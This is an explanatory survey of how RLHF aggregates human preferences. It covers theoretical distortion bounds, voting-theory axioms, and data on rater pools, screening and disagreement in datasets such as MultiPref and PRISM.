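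In their model, every user values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1. Asked to compare two answers, a user picks the first with probability

sigmoid(β × (value of the first − value of the second)).

Here β measures how sharply raters' choices follow their values, and is the same for every rater. The developer has unlimited comparisons but no record of who made them, and can give each answer any score. The analysis considers one prompt at a time, so it excludes errors in generalising from one prompt to another.

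Voting theorists first used distortion to study elections in which voters submit only rankings, where the Borda rule's distortion is infinite. Noisy choices, as in the college-aid example, carry some information about how strong a preference is. Gölz and colleagues show that with such choices, the Borda rule's distortion has an upper limit that depends on β but not on the number of answers.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

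Suppose β = 5 and there are many possible answers. One of them, A, has utility 1 for 4.8% of users and 0 for everyone else. Each of the other answers has utility 0.02 for the remaining 95.2% and 0 for the 4.8%. The minority's strong preference for A and the majority's slight preference against it cancel out, so A wins half of its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly among themselves, so every comparison in the dataset is effectively 50/50 and no method can pick out A except by luck. Yet A's mean utility is 0.048, which is 2.53 times the others' 0.019.

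The sigmoid curve causes this loss because it flattens out. The minority's gap in value is 50 times the majority's, but it moves the probability of choosing A only about 20 times as far from one half. For any β, the same construction gives a lower bound on distortion of

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

| β | Chance that a user picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for RLHF with no KL limit |
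|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case gets worse when raters choose more carefully, as in the college-aid example. Gölz and colleagues consider a rater with a 1% chance of picking the worst answer over the best. This corresponds to β = 4.6 and a bound of 2.34, which they call "a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee".

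The bound applies to every possible method only if each user supplies a single comparison. With several comparisons per user, a method could detect that the same few people choose A every time. The bound then applies only to methods that rarely pick an answer that loses to every other answer in pairwise votes. RLHF is one of these methods, so the bound still applies to it when each user supplies more comparisons.

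Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower bound exactly. Without using scores, it searches for a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. The trained policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility. At β = 5, this guarantees at least 1/2.53 of that policy's average utility. RLHF has no comparable guarantee. Even with no KL limit, its worst-case distortion grows at least as fast as β, which is about twice the lower bound when β is large.

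### How a KL limit can make the loss much larger

In practice the policy has to stay near the starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The result also applies to DPO, which has the same distortion as RLHF in their model.

The proof uses three answers, A, B and C, and the following numbers illustrate it at β = 5. For 97% of users, C has a utility of 1, A has 0.2 and B has 0. For the other 3%, B has a utility of 1 and A and C have 0. A's mean utility is 0.194 and B's is 0.03, and A wins 71% of direct comparisons with B. But both nearly always lose to C. B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C, mostly because the minority prefers it, and A wins 3.2%.

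Now suppose C appears in the dataset 150 times as often as A or B. Nearly all the evidence about A and B then comes from their comparisons with C, where B does slightly better than A, so the reward model scores B above A. This does harm only if the policy can't produce C, which has the highest score and the highest utility. The KL limit puts C out of reach if the starting model almost never writes it. The policy then produces B, which has 6.5 times less utility than A.

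Adjusting the size of the minority and making C even more common can raise this factor to about 8.7 at β = 5 and about 640 at β = 10. Nash learning stays within the lower bound from the table in both cases, because it compares A and B directly instead of through their scores.

Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can even be arbitrarily large, at any β, if the developer doesn't choose the two answers in a pair independently, for instance by comparing some answers mainly with particular other answers. They apply this finding to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Arena shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others, so its pairs are not independent.

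### The reply from Oko and colleagues

The exponential result depends on a dataset full of answers that the starting model rarely writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), examines that case. It is partly a refinement of the earlier work, and Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

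The number B measures the mismatch. It is an upper limit on the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the starting model. In a typical range of KL penalties, RLHF's distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B. B is at least 4.6 if an answer is 100 times as common in the data as in the starting model's output, and at least 9.2 if it is 10,000 times as common. The mismatch therefore has to be enormous for the loss to come close to the 640 in the example above. When there is no mismatch, distortion is at most a constant multiple of β, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

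The two papers also analyse slightly different procedures. Oko and colleagues study RLHF with reward clipping, which caps how high or low a score can go, while the earlier proof has no cap. Both results can therefore be correct. The earlier proof shows what can happen with any mix of compared answers, while Oko and colleagues show that the damage is limited once the mix is reasonably close to the model's own output.

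According to the conference's lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF without mismatch can produce a model "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". The theorem in the abstract is weaker, since it measures RLHF against the best guarantee any method could achieve from the same comparisons. At β = 5, that guarantee still allows a loss by a factor of 2.53.

A developer can meet the new condition by asking raters to compare the starting model's own answers, but reusing comparisons between other models' answers might not meet it. Cai and Li's proposal to pair an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model does not meet it, and also breaks the assumption that the two answers in a pair are independent.

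### Condorcet cycles and voting axioms

Distortion only makes sense if different people's utilities are on a common scale. Some researchers avoid that assumption by testing RLHF against axioms from voting theory, which refer only to how raters rank the answers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, concentrate on two:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, the reward model must rank it higher.
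- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority of raters on every pair of answers, the reward model must produce that ranking.

The second axiom is conditional because majority preferences can form a Condorcet cycle, like the earlier one in which two thirds of raters preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, since A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) cite a theoretical result that, with only three raters, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the answers approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

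If the reward model can give each answer any score, its ranking follows the Borda count, which satisfies Pareto optimality but can violate pairwise majority consistency. Ge and colleagues study a more restricted model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that fitting this model with Bradley–Terry violates both axioms for some rater pools. The proof covers a broad class of loss functions, so switching to another common loss would not fix the problem.

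It is surprising that a model trained on raters' choices could go against all of them at once. A small case, which uses feature values from the proof, shows how. Suppose the two features are detail and courtesy, and three answers have these values:

| | Detail | Courtesy | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.54 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every rater likes courtesy. Sixty percent like detail just as much and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% dislike detail twice as much as they like courtesy and rank the answers C, B, A. All three pairs therefore split 60/40, and the best fit spaces the scores evenly, 0.27 apart. A has one more unit of detail than B and the same courtesy, so a unit of detail must have a weight of 0.27. B also has one more unit of detail than C, which accounts for B's whole lead over C. Courtesy therefore gets a weight of zero, even though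 it is the only quality all the raters value.

Suppose each answer also has a near-copy with very slightly less detail and a little more courtesy, where the gain in courtesy is twice the drop in detail. Every rater prefers each copy to its original. The reward model gives no weight to courtesy, so it ranks each copy lower. Training barely corrects this, because the copies are so similar to the originals that ranking them correctly would hardly reduce the training loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the actual proof works in much the same way, using two answers that differ by a vanishing amount and that all raters rank in the same order.

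A large reward model learns its features as well as their weights, so it has more freedom than the model in the proof. The violation in this example also involves nearly identical answers, so ranking them in the wrong order does users little harm. It is more worrying that courtesy no longer affects the scores, because the same weights will apply to answers that differ greatly in courtesy.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It respects every unanimous preference and otherwise favours answers that win more majority contests. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than Bradley–Terry fitting with the same kind of linear reward model. It is not yet known whether the approach extends to non-linear reward models or how to run it efficiently with many answers.

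### A defence based on one label per pair

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* suggests that RLHF works so well despite failing such basic tests because developers usually collect only one label per pair of answers. If exactly one rater labels each pair, the recorded share for every pair is either 0% or 100%. An answer's Borda count then depends only on how many rivals it beats, so an answer that beats all of them must come first. The paper proves that, under this assumption, RLHF picks the Condorcet winner whenever the labels contain one, and satisfies pairwise majority consistency.

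This defence is weak because the "majority" for each pair is one person. In the earlier pool, 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, so most raters prefer A to each of the others. If a different rater, chosen at random, labels each of the three pairs, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the other 24%. The reward model reproduces these labels accurately, but they rank B first more often than A, the pool's actual winner.

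In InstructGPT, one rater ranked all the answers to a given prompt, which avoids the cycle. The reward model then recovers that rater's ranking. The theorem also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts. Over thousands of similar prompts, single labels from different raters roughly match the pool's shares when combined, and the problems of the Borda count probably return.

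*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* acknowledges that the good behaviour is "largely incidental", a side effect of saving money. It also shows that Pareto optimality can fail under the same assumption. If a prompt has three answers and the three labels comparing them form a cycle, all three answers get equal scores, even though the only label on each pair favours one answer over the other.

For developers who collect several labels per pair, the paper recommends training on the majority label, which produces the Copeland rule. With complete rankings from all raters and unrestricted scores, this satisfies both axioms and also ranks the Condorcet winner first. Ge and colleagues had already considered the same loss for linear scores and found that it meets only the majority axiom. They prove that no linear rule based on majority preferences alone can guarantee Pareto optimality. The results fit together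 once the assumptions stand side by side:

| Scores | Labels used in training | Pareto optimality | Pairwise majority consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | All raters' labels, pooled | Yes | No |
| Linear in fixed features | All raters' labels, pooled | No | No |
| Unrestricted | One rater per pair | No | Yes, for the recorded labels |
| Unrestricted | Majority label | Yes | Yes |
| Linear in fixed features | Majority label | No | Yes |

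Neither axiom protects a minority that disagrees with the majority. Training on majority labels also discards the size of each majority, which a policy would need to match the raters' preferences. A developer who adopts this fix to satisfy the axioms makes preference collapse more likely.

### High averages and badly served minorities

Even a method with no distortion can treat some users very badly. Suppose 90% of users value answer A at 0.9 and the other 10% value it at 0, while everyone values answer B at 0.8. A's mean is 0.81 and B's is 0.80, so a method that maximizes the average always gives A. Compared with getting B, each user in the majority gains 0.1 and each user in the minority loses 0.8. Giving everyone B would lower the average by about 1%.

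RLHF also favours A. At β = 5, A wins 56% of comparisons, and with τ = 0.1 a policy that starts with even odds ends up giving A 92% of the time. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has limits, writing that high average utility is "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a diverse population. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* adds a criterion, group preference matching, which requires fairness across subgroups when no single Bradley–Terry model fits the pool, and finds that RLHF does not meet it.

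*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows how a developer could write such protection into the objective. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features. A model's "impact" is a list of numbers, one per feature, showing how much the model's choices raise or lower that feature on average in use. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature, so total welfare is a linear function of impact. The achievable impacts also form a convex set, meaning any blend of two achievable impacts is achievable too.

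This makes it fairly easy to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case. In the example with A and B, if the minority's mean utility must be at least 0.5, the policy can give A up to 37.5% of the time. This lowers the overall mean only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.804. If the majority valued B at 0.1, the same rule would lower the overall mean from 0.81 to 0.41, and someone would have to decide whether the protection was worth that loss. The developer would also need to know what each group wants, which anonymous comparisons don't reveal.

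The same paper examines random dictatorship, in which the developer picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody can gain by misreporting under this rule, and a single model can reproduce its expected impact. Ordinary RLHF also produces that impact if raters always choose the answer they prefer and each rater supplies the same share of labels on every question. In the 60/40 pool, the result is the 60/40 policy that Xiao and colleagues aim for. But a small group can benefit very little from a proportional share. In the example with A and B, the policy would give B a tenth of the time, and the minority's mean utility would be 0.08.

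## Who the raters have been

A reward model trained on pooled judgements weights each group of raters by its share of those judgements, so its scores depend on whom the developer hires and how much each person labels. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a survey of the people whose labels had trained an early assistant, and these two rater pools are among the best documented.

### OpenAI's contractors

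OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a supplier of labelled data. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, which 19 answered. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The rest came from seven other countries, including Albania, Brazil and Zimbabwe. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and the half of the pool that didn't reply may have differed.

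The paper describes the contractors as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. This description fits the survey only loosely, since some respondents were Bangladeshi and Bangladesh is in South Asia. Most respondents were not American, although over 96% of the text in the dataset was in English.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic recruited raters for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) from Upwork and from US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks. It had also tried international MTurk workers, but spot checks suggested that their data was worse, though the researchers did not study this systematically.

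Anthropic chose regular raters from the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. It kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, because it expected people who write well to judge well too. With the Upwork hires, these "select" workers numbered about 30. A larger group of general workers mostly did red teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful answers.

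Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 pairs and agreed with them about 63% of the time, a rate they call poor. InstructGPT's 73% measures agreement between raters, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on the raters' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, perhaps because pooling the labels had cancelled some individual errors.

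| | OpenAI (19 replies) | Anthropic, general workers (115) | Anthropic, select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |

A pool hired only in the United States can have different proportions. In *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming study whose participants all lived in the US, 55% were White and 24% were Black.

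The table is a count of people, some of whom supplied far more of the training judgements than others. Among Anthropic's select workers, the MTurk half usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons, so an average MTurk worker supplied roughly four to six times as many as an average Upwork worker. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), also from Anthropic, reports that about 50 of some 300 workers produced 80% of the attacks. Because the surveys were anonymous, respondents' age or education can't be linked to the labels they supplied, and each demographic group's share of the judgements is unknown for both companies.

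### How an agreement test changes a pool

OpenAI gave applicants a four-part screening test. The first two parts measured how often they agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers. In the third, researchers graded the applicants' own replies to sensitive prompts. The soft pass marks were 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the replies. In the fourth, applicants said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI asked this to get some variety among raters, because it could not legally hire by demographic group.

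*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that researchers typically screen raters this way, keeping only those who agree closely with experts. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some researchers pick the best performers, for example those with high agreement, as "super raters".

An agreement test removes careless applicants, but also careful ones who disagree with the researchers. Suppose 70% of applicants share the researchers' view on some contested subject and 30% hold the opposite view. Everyone is equally careful and marks the answer they don't prefer 20% of the time. The test has 20 items, five of them on that subject, and the pass mark is 15.

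| | Share the researchers' view | Hold the opposite view |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 70% | 30% |
| Agreement on the 15 ordinary items | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement on the 5 contested items | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of passing | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the hired pool | 90% | 10% |

Screening shrinks the minority by two thirds before the developer averages any labels. On a contested pair, the share of labels for the majority's answer rises from 62% to 74%, and the gap between the two answers' reward scores more than doubles, from 0.49 to 1.06. Yet if a quarter of the later work is on contested subjects, the rate at which two random raters agree rises only from 64% to 66%. A published agreement rate can therefore be almost the same whether or not screening has removed most of a minority.

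The test shifts the pool towards the researchers' views, which may not be the majority's. If the researchers in this example agreed with the 30%, that group would make up 63% of the hired pool. If all 20 items had undisputed answers, four fifths of each group would pass and the pool would stay at 70/30. A developer who wants only to exclude careless people can therefore use uncontroversial questions. OpenAI's test focused on sensitive text, where people's judgements probably differ more.

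It is hard to say how much OpenAI's test changed its pool, because Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many applicants failed or how they differed from those who passed. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, without screening them, to check whether the model pleased people outside the pool. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, so by this measure screening did not produce an unusually uniform pool.

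Anthropic considered selecting workers by agreement scores but found the scores misleading. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower scores. Selecting by these scores would have favoured people who stuck to easy subjects.

### Language, pay and instructions

Other hiring rules also change who takes part. *A Survey of Large Language Models* lists a suitable level of education and excellent English among the requirements for raters. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports that about two thirds of its workers had a college degree, compared with 32.9% of the US population in Census data, so a developer who required a degree would exclude most Americans.

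Pay affects how much each person labels. Anthropic paid MTurk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five red-teaming conversations, and Upwork workers $20 an hour. The task rate encouraged quick work, and paying this way gives the fastest workers the most influence over the reward model. Some red teamers submitted many attacks with little thought by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another.

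Written instructions can suppress disagreement without removing anyone from the pool. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could favour one answer in training and the other in evaluation without changing their mind. Ouyang and colleagues also suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

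How often raters agree also depends on the question they are asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had raters judge helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when a single question covered both. Some of the disagreement on the single question probably came from raters who saw the same strengths and faults in an answer but weighed them differently. With separate questions, the developer does that weighing instead, by choosing how to combine the two scores.

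Developers can also discard labels after collecting them. Anthropic let raters mark how strong a preference was, dropped comparisons with the weakest mark, and weighted the rest equally. Removing these near-ties may be harmless for a single rater. But if one group tends to have mild preferences on a subject and another has strong ones, the filter removes more of the first group's labels, so the second group supplies a larger share of those that remain.

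### Experts, users and AI models

The early papers showed where generalist raters struggled. OpenAI told its contractors to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. Some of them used a translation service for simple instructions in other languages. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* questions whether crowdworkers could assess answers about making bombs or methamphetamine, and suggests bringing in specialist organisations.

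Some newer datasets rely on experts instead. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses HelpSteer3, a preference dataset labelled by experts that covers general conversation, code, science and several languages. Expertise helps most where an answer can be right or wrong, because the rater's job there is to supply evidence of which it is. A programmer's expertise gives them no special authority on tone or politics, and specialists may have less varied views on these than crowdworkers do.

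Wang and colleagues, who include members of Alibaba's Qwen team, also built a test set for creative writing. Three people labelled each of 350 samples, and the researchers discarded every sample the three disagreed on, leaving 207. Readers can reasonably differ about a story, so some of the discarded 41% probably reflected differences in taste rather than labelling errors. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a reward model can predict that readers will disagree.

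The same filter would distort training data. If 70% of a pool always prefers answer a and the rest always prefer b, three raters chosen at random all agree 37% of the time, and 93% of these unanimous verdicts are for a. Training only on these verdicts would triple the gap between the two answers' scores, from 0.85 to 2.54, which affects the policy as much as cutting the KL penalty to a third of its strength.

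Users are another pool of raters. They know what they wanted from a prompt, which a hired rater has to guess. Companies already train on users' ratings, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. But a company can't easily test users in advance, because it doesn't control what they ask and can't require them to repeat a judgement.

Cai and Li propose screening users afterwards by an attentiveness score. Calculating it requires an estimate of how often the population prefers the stronger of two models, which they suggest getting from a few tens of samples labelled by engineers or language experts. This is again a form of agreement test, with those experts as the standard. If the experts chose the stronger model's answers 80% of the time and careful users chose them 60% of the time, the method would give those users an attentiveness of only one third. Cai and Li suggest grouping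 users or taking their prompts into account when preferences differ, but their main analysis assumes one known rate for everyone.

Besides replacing raters, AI models can decide what raters see and whose labels count. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used them in both of these ways to build a dataset about AI agents that reveal private information. Three language models wrote the scenarios and candidate answers, then judged the answers. A pair of answers reached human raters only if most of the AI judges agreed that one was better. The human raters were 599 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They supplied 3,516 judgements, about six each, so no small group dominates the dataset as one did at Anthropic.

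Another model reviewed the raters' written explanations and flagged vague ones. Tamber and colleagues manually checked raters with many flagged explanations and removed those they confirmed as poor raters, along with all their labels. After a manual review, they also dropped judgements marked "unsure". The remaining raters agreed on 78% of preferences, partly because they never saw pairs on which the AI judges had failed to reach a majority.

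One argument for replacing raters is that an AI judge can match the average rating better than most individual raters do. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), an evaluation of how well AI assistants support human agency, tested this with 468 Prolific workers who rated 900 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 against the mean human rating, while individual workers scored 0.32 on average against the mean of the others. The comparison supports using o3 to estimate an average, but it treats a worker with an unusual, stable opinion the same as a careless one. The researchers tended to side with o3 when it disagreed with the workers, and they suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time.

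### What developers disclose

Most of these details come from research papers and datasets, and companies reveal much less about the models they sell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Anthropic's by 5. The researchers changed many questions for 2025, so part of the fall may come from a harder test, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they once disclosed. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

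The first edition, in 2023, found all ten companies it scored opaque about the people who worked on their data. In 2024, several companies said they used no human labour to create training data. The 2025 edition moved its questions about data workers into a broader group of 12 questions on how companies acquire data. These cover the main sources of new human-written data and the instructions given to workers, as well as licensed, public and AI-generated data. A company's overall score therefore doesn't show how much it has revealed about its raters.

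Even a complete description of a rater pool would not show how the pool affected the model. If 80% of the judgements come from graduates, that may hardly matter on most subjects, because graduates might rate most answers as other people do, but it could matter a great deal on the few subjects where they differ. The starting model, the instructions and the choice of candidate answers also influence the result, and a demographic table can't separate their effects from the raters'. To measure the pool's effect, a researcher has to change the pool, keep everything else the same and compare the trained models.

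## How far raters disagree, and whether it is noise

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair of answers, but a few have labels from several people for the same pair, and a few others include details about each rater. These datasets leave little doubt that raters often disagree, but the reasons are harder to establish.

### Several raters on the same pair

MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons between answers from six language models. Four people judged each pair: two ordinary crowdworkers and two raters classed as experts, partly because of their education. They could call one answer slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. The 189 raters, recruited through Prolific, judged an average of about 225 pairs each.

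*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that MultiPref's raters disagreed about the winner on 39% of pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The figure was 24% in HelpSteer2, which about 1,000 US crowdworkers labelled, but the two rates are not strictly comparable because HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so a developer who downloaded it would have seen less disagreement than there was among the raters.

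On 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. Some of the other disagreements could be near-ties on which raters happened to choose differently.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, treated MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers as two separate pools and asked whether they would produce the same labels. Each pair's two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, which left the expert pool without a majority label. Jha therefore compared the pools only on the 2,885 pairs (27.6%) where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The pools gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs, including cases where one pool chose a tie, and picked opposite winners on 9.2% (about 265 pairs).

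A second dataset, from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, gave similar results. The benchmark's authors and recruited experts judged some of the same answers. On 246 items where each pool was unanimous within itself, the two pools gave different labels 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

Jha calls the 9.2% a floor, because unanimous pairs are probably the easier ones. The rate depends heavily on how split pools are counted. If a split counts as a tie, the pools pick opposite winners on 2.5% of all 10,461 pairs, which is the same 265 or so pairs divided by a larger total. If a split pool always has to pick a winner, the rate can reach 29.8%.

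Much of the 23.6% disagreement between experts and crowdworkers could arise between any two pairs of raters. Suppose there is only one kind of rater, who on every comparison has a 67% chance of choosing one answer, a 20% chance of choosing the other and a 13% chance of calling a tie. Two such raters agree 51% of the time, about as often as MultiPref's experts did. If we take two pairs of these raters and keep only the comparisons on which the two raters in each pair agree, the pairs give different labels 20% of the time and name opposite winners 14% of the time.

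The results show that a pair's label depends a good deal on who judged it, but the measured rates don't establish that experts and crowdworkers want different things. A better test of that would be whether experts disagree with crowdworkers more often than with each other.

### Why the ranking of models did not change

Jha got the same ranking of the six models in MultiPref from each pool's labels, and likewise for the six in MT-Bench. A model's win rate averages thousands of comparisons, so reversals that help the model on some pairs tend to cancel those that hurt it on others. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points.

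Two neighbouring models swap places only if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. That difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, while the gaps in MultiPref's ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The closest two models had a 38% chance of swapping but did not swap. When Jha redrew the set of comparisons at random many times, at least one model changed place in 28% of the draws.

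When more models are ranked over the same range of scores, the gaps between them are smaller. Jha estimates that changing the pool would move at least one model with a probability of 86% in a ranking of ten, and more than 99.9% in a ranking of twenty. These figures are rough because the formula behind them assumes equal gaps. For six models, it gives 28% with equal gaps of 4 points, which matches the redrawn samples, but about 60% with the actual gaps. Longer rankings are still almost certainly more likely to change with the pool, since real leaderboards tend to bunch models more tightly than the formula assumes.

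Jha argues that averaging protects a ranking but not anything that uses labels pair by pair, including reward-model training. This conjecture is probably too strong, because a reward model combines evidence from many similar pairs, so random reversals partly cancel. Reversals that follow a pattern would not. For example, if experts consistently preferred shorter answers, a reward model trained on their labels would learn the same preference.

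### AI judges leaned towards the crowd

Jha tested only one pair-by-pair use of labels, which was to check AI judges. Developers often validate these judges by reporting how often they agree with humans. Three open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, each judged 2,500 MultiPref pairs, with the answers shown in both orders. All three agreed more with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The first judge matched the crowdworkers on 53.8% of pairs and the experts on 46.9%, so a developer could report either number as its agreement with humans.

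These figures cover only pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. Over all pairs, the lean shrinks to between 2 and 4 points, and for two of the judges it could be zero. Swapping the order of the answers had a much larger effect, reversing the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs. Jha suggests that the judges may have picked up crowdworkers' tastes from their training data, but could not check this.

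### PRISM: who the raters were

Unlike MultiPref, PRISM has extensive information about each rater but no items rated by more than one person. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific. They aimed for 300 people each in the UK and the US, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and spread the rest across 33 other country studies. The sample still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone speaks English.

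Participants first described themselves, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. Each then held about six conversations, two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 language models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues did not tell participants what makes a good answer, whereas OpenAI told its contractors which qualities to prioritize.

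Participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter in a model, giving them average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their own values. That averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so some cared a great deal and others hardly at all. Their ratings of model answers are harder to compare, because each participant wrote their own prompts and no two people rated the same answers. If one group gave lower scores, the cause could be different tastes or harder questions.

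### Candidate answers that hide a preference

The survey behind Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta, showed the same answers to many people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers, two at opposite ends of a scale of values and one in between. The fourth was a default answer from Meta's Llama model.

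The analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from concern with physical and economic security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). In all five countries, people's choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly towards each combination of extremes. The researchers had chosen the answers to differ in values, so these results don't show how often people would split over the answers a model normally writes.

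Zhang, Milli and colleagues found much less variation among language models than among people. They gave 21 models the same prompts and had an AI judge place the replies on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. In English, nearly all the models came out secular and self-expressive, covering a range that contained only 41% of the human participants' scores. On average, when a model wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one leaned towards traditional values 15% of the time, and at least one leaned towards survival values 30% of the time.

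Raters can only express preferences among the replies they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some raters would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, a religious rater can only pick the best of them, and the label looks like one from a rater who wanted a secular reply.

To measure the effect, Zhang, Milli and colleagues took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge always choose the answer closer to one particular value, as if every rater in the pool had the same preference. Fine-tuning on these labels barely changed the models when the candidates were ordinary answers, even ones from 21 different models. The tuned models beat the originals on the chosen value only about half the time. When a single model wrote all four candidates together and was told to represent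 diverse values, the tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge chose the labels and scored the results, but it did so in every condition, so its errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

A developer who hires a more varied pool of raters but keeps the usual candidate responses may therefore see little change. The Community Alignment dataset uses the more varied responses. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters, who are a different group from the people in the survey. At least ten raters judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt.

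### Error, ambiguity, taste or values

The averaged-rater assumption treats disagreement as the result of error, such as a rater misreading an answer, getting tired or clicking the wrong button. Zhang, Wang and colleagues challenge this view. They read 50 disputed pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and recorded what the raters might have disagreed about, often listing several possible causes for one pair.

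| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
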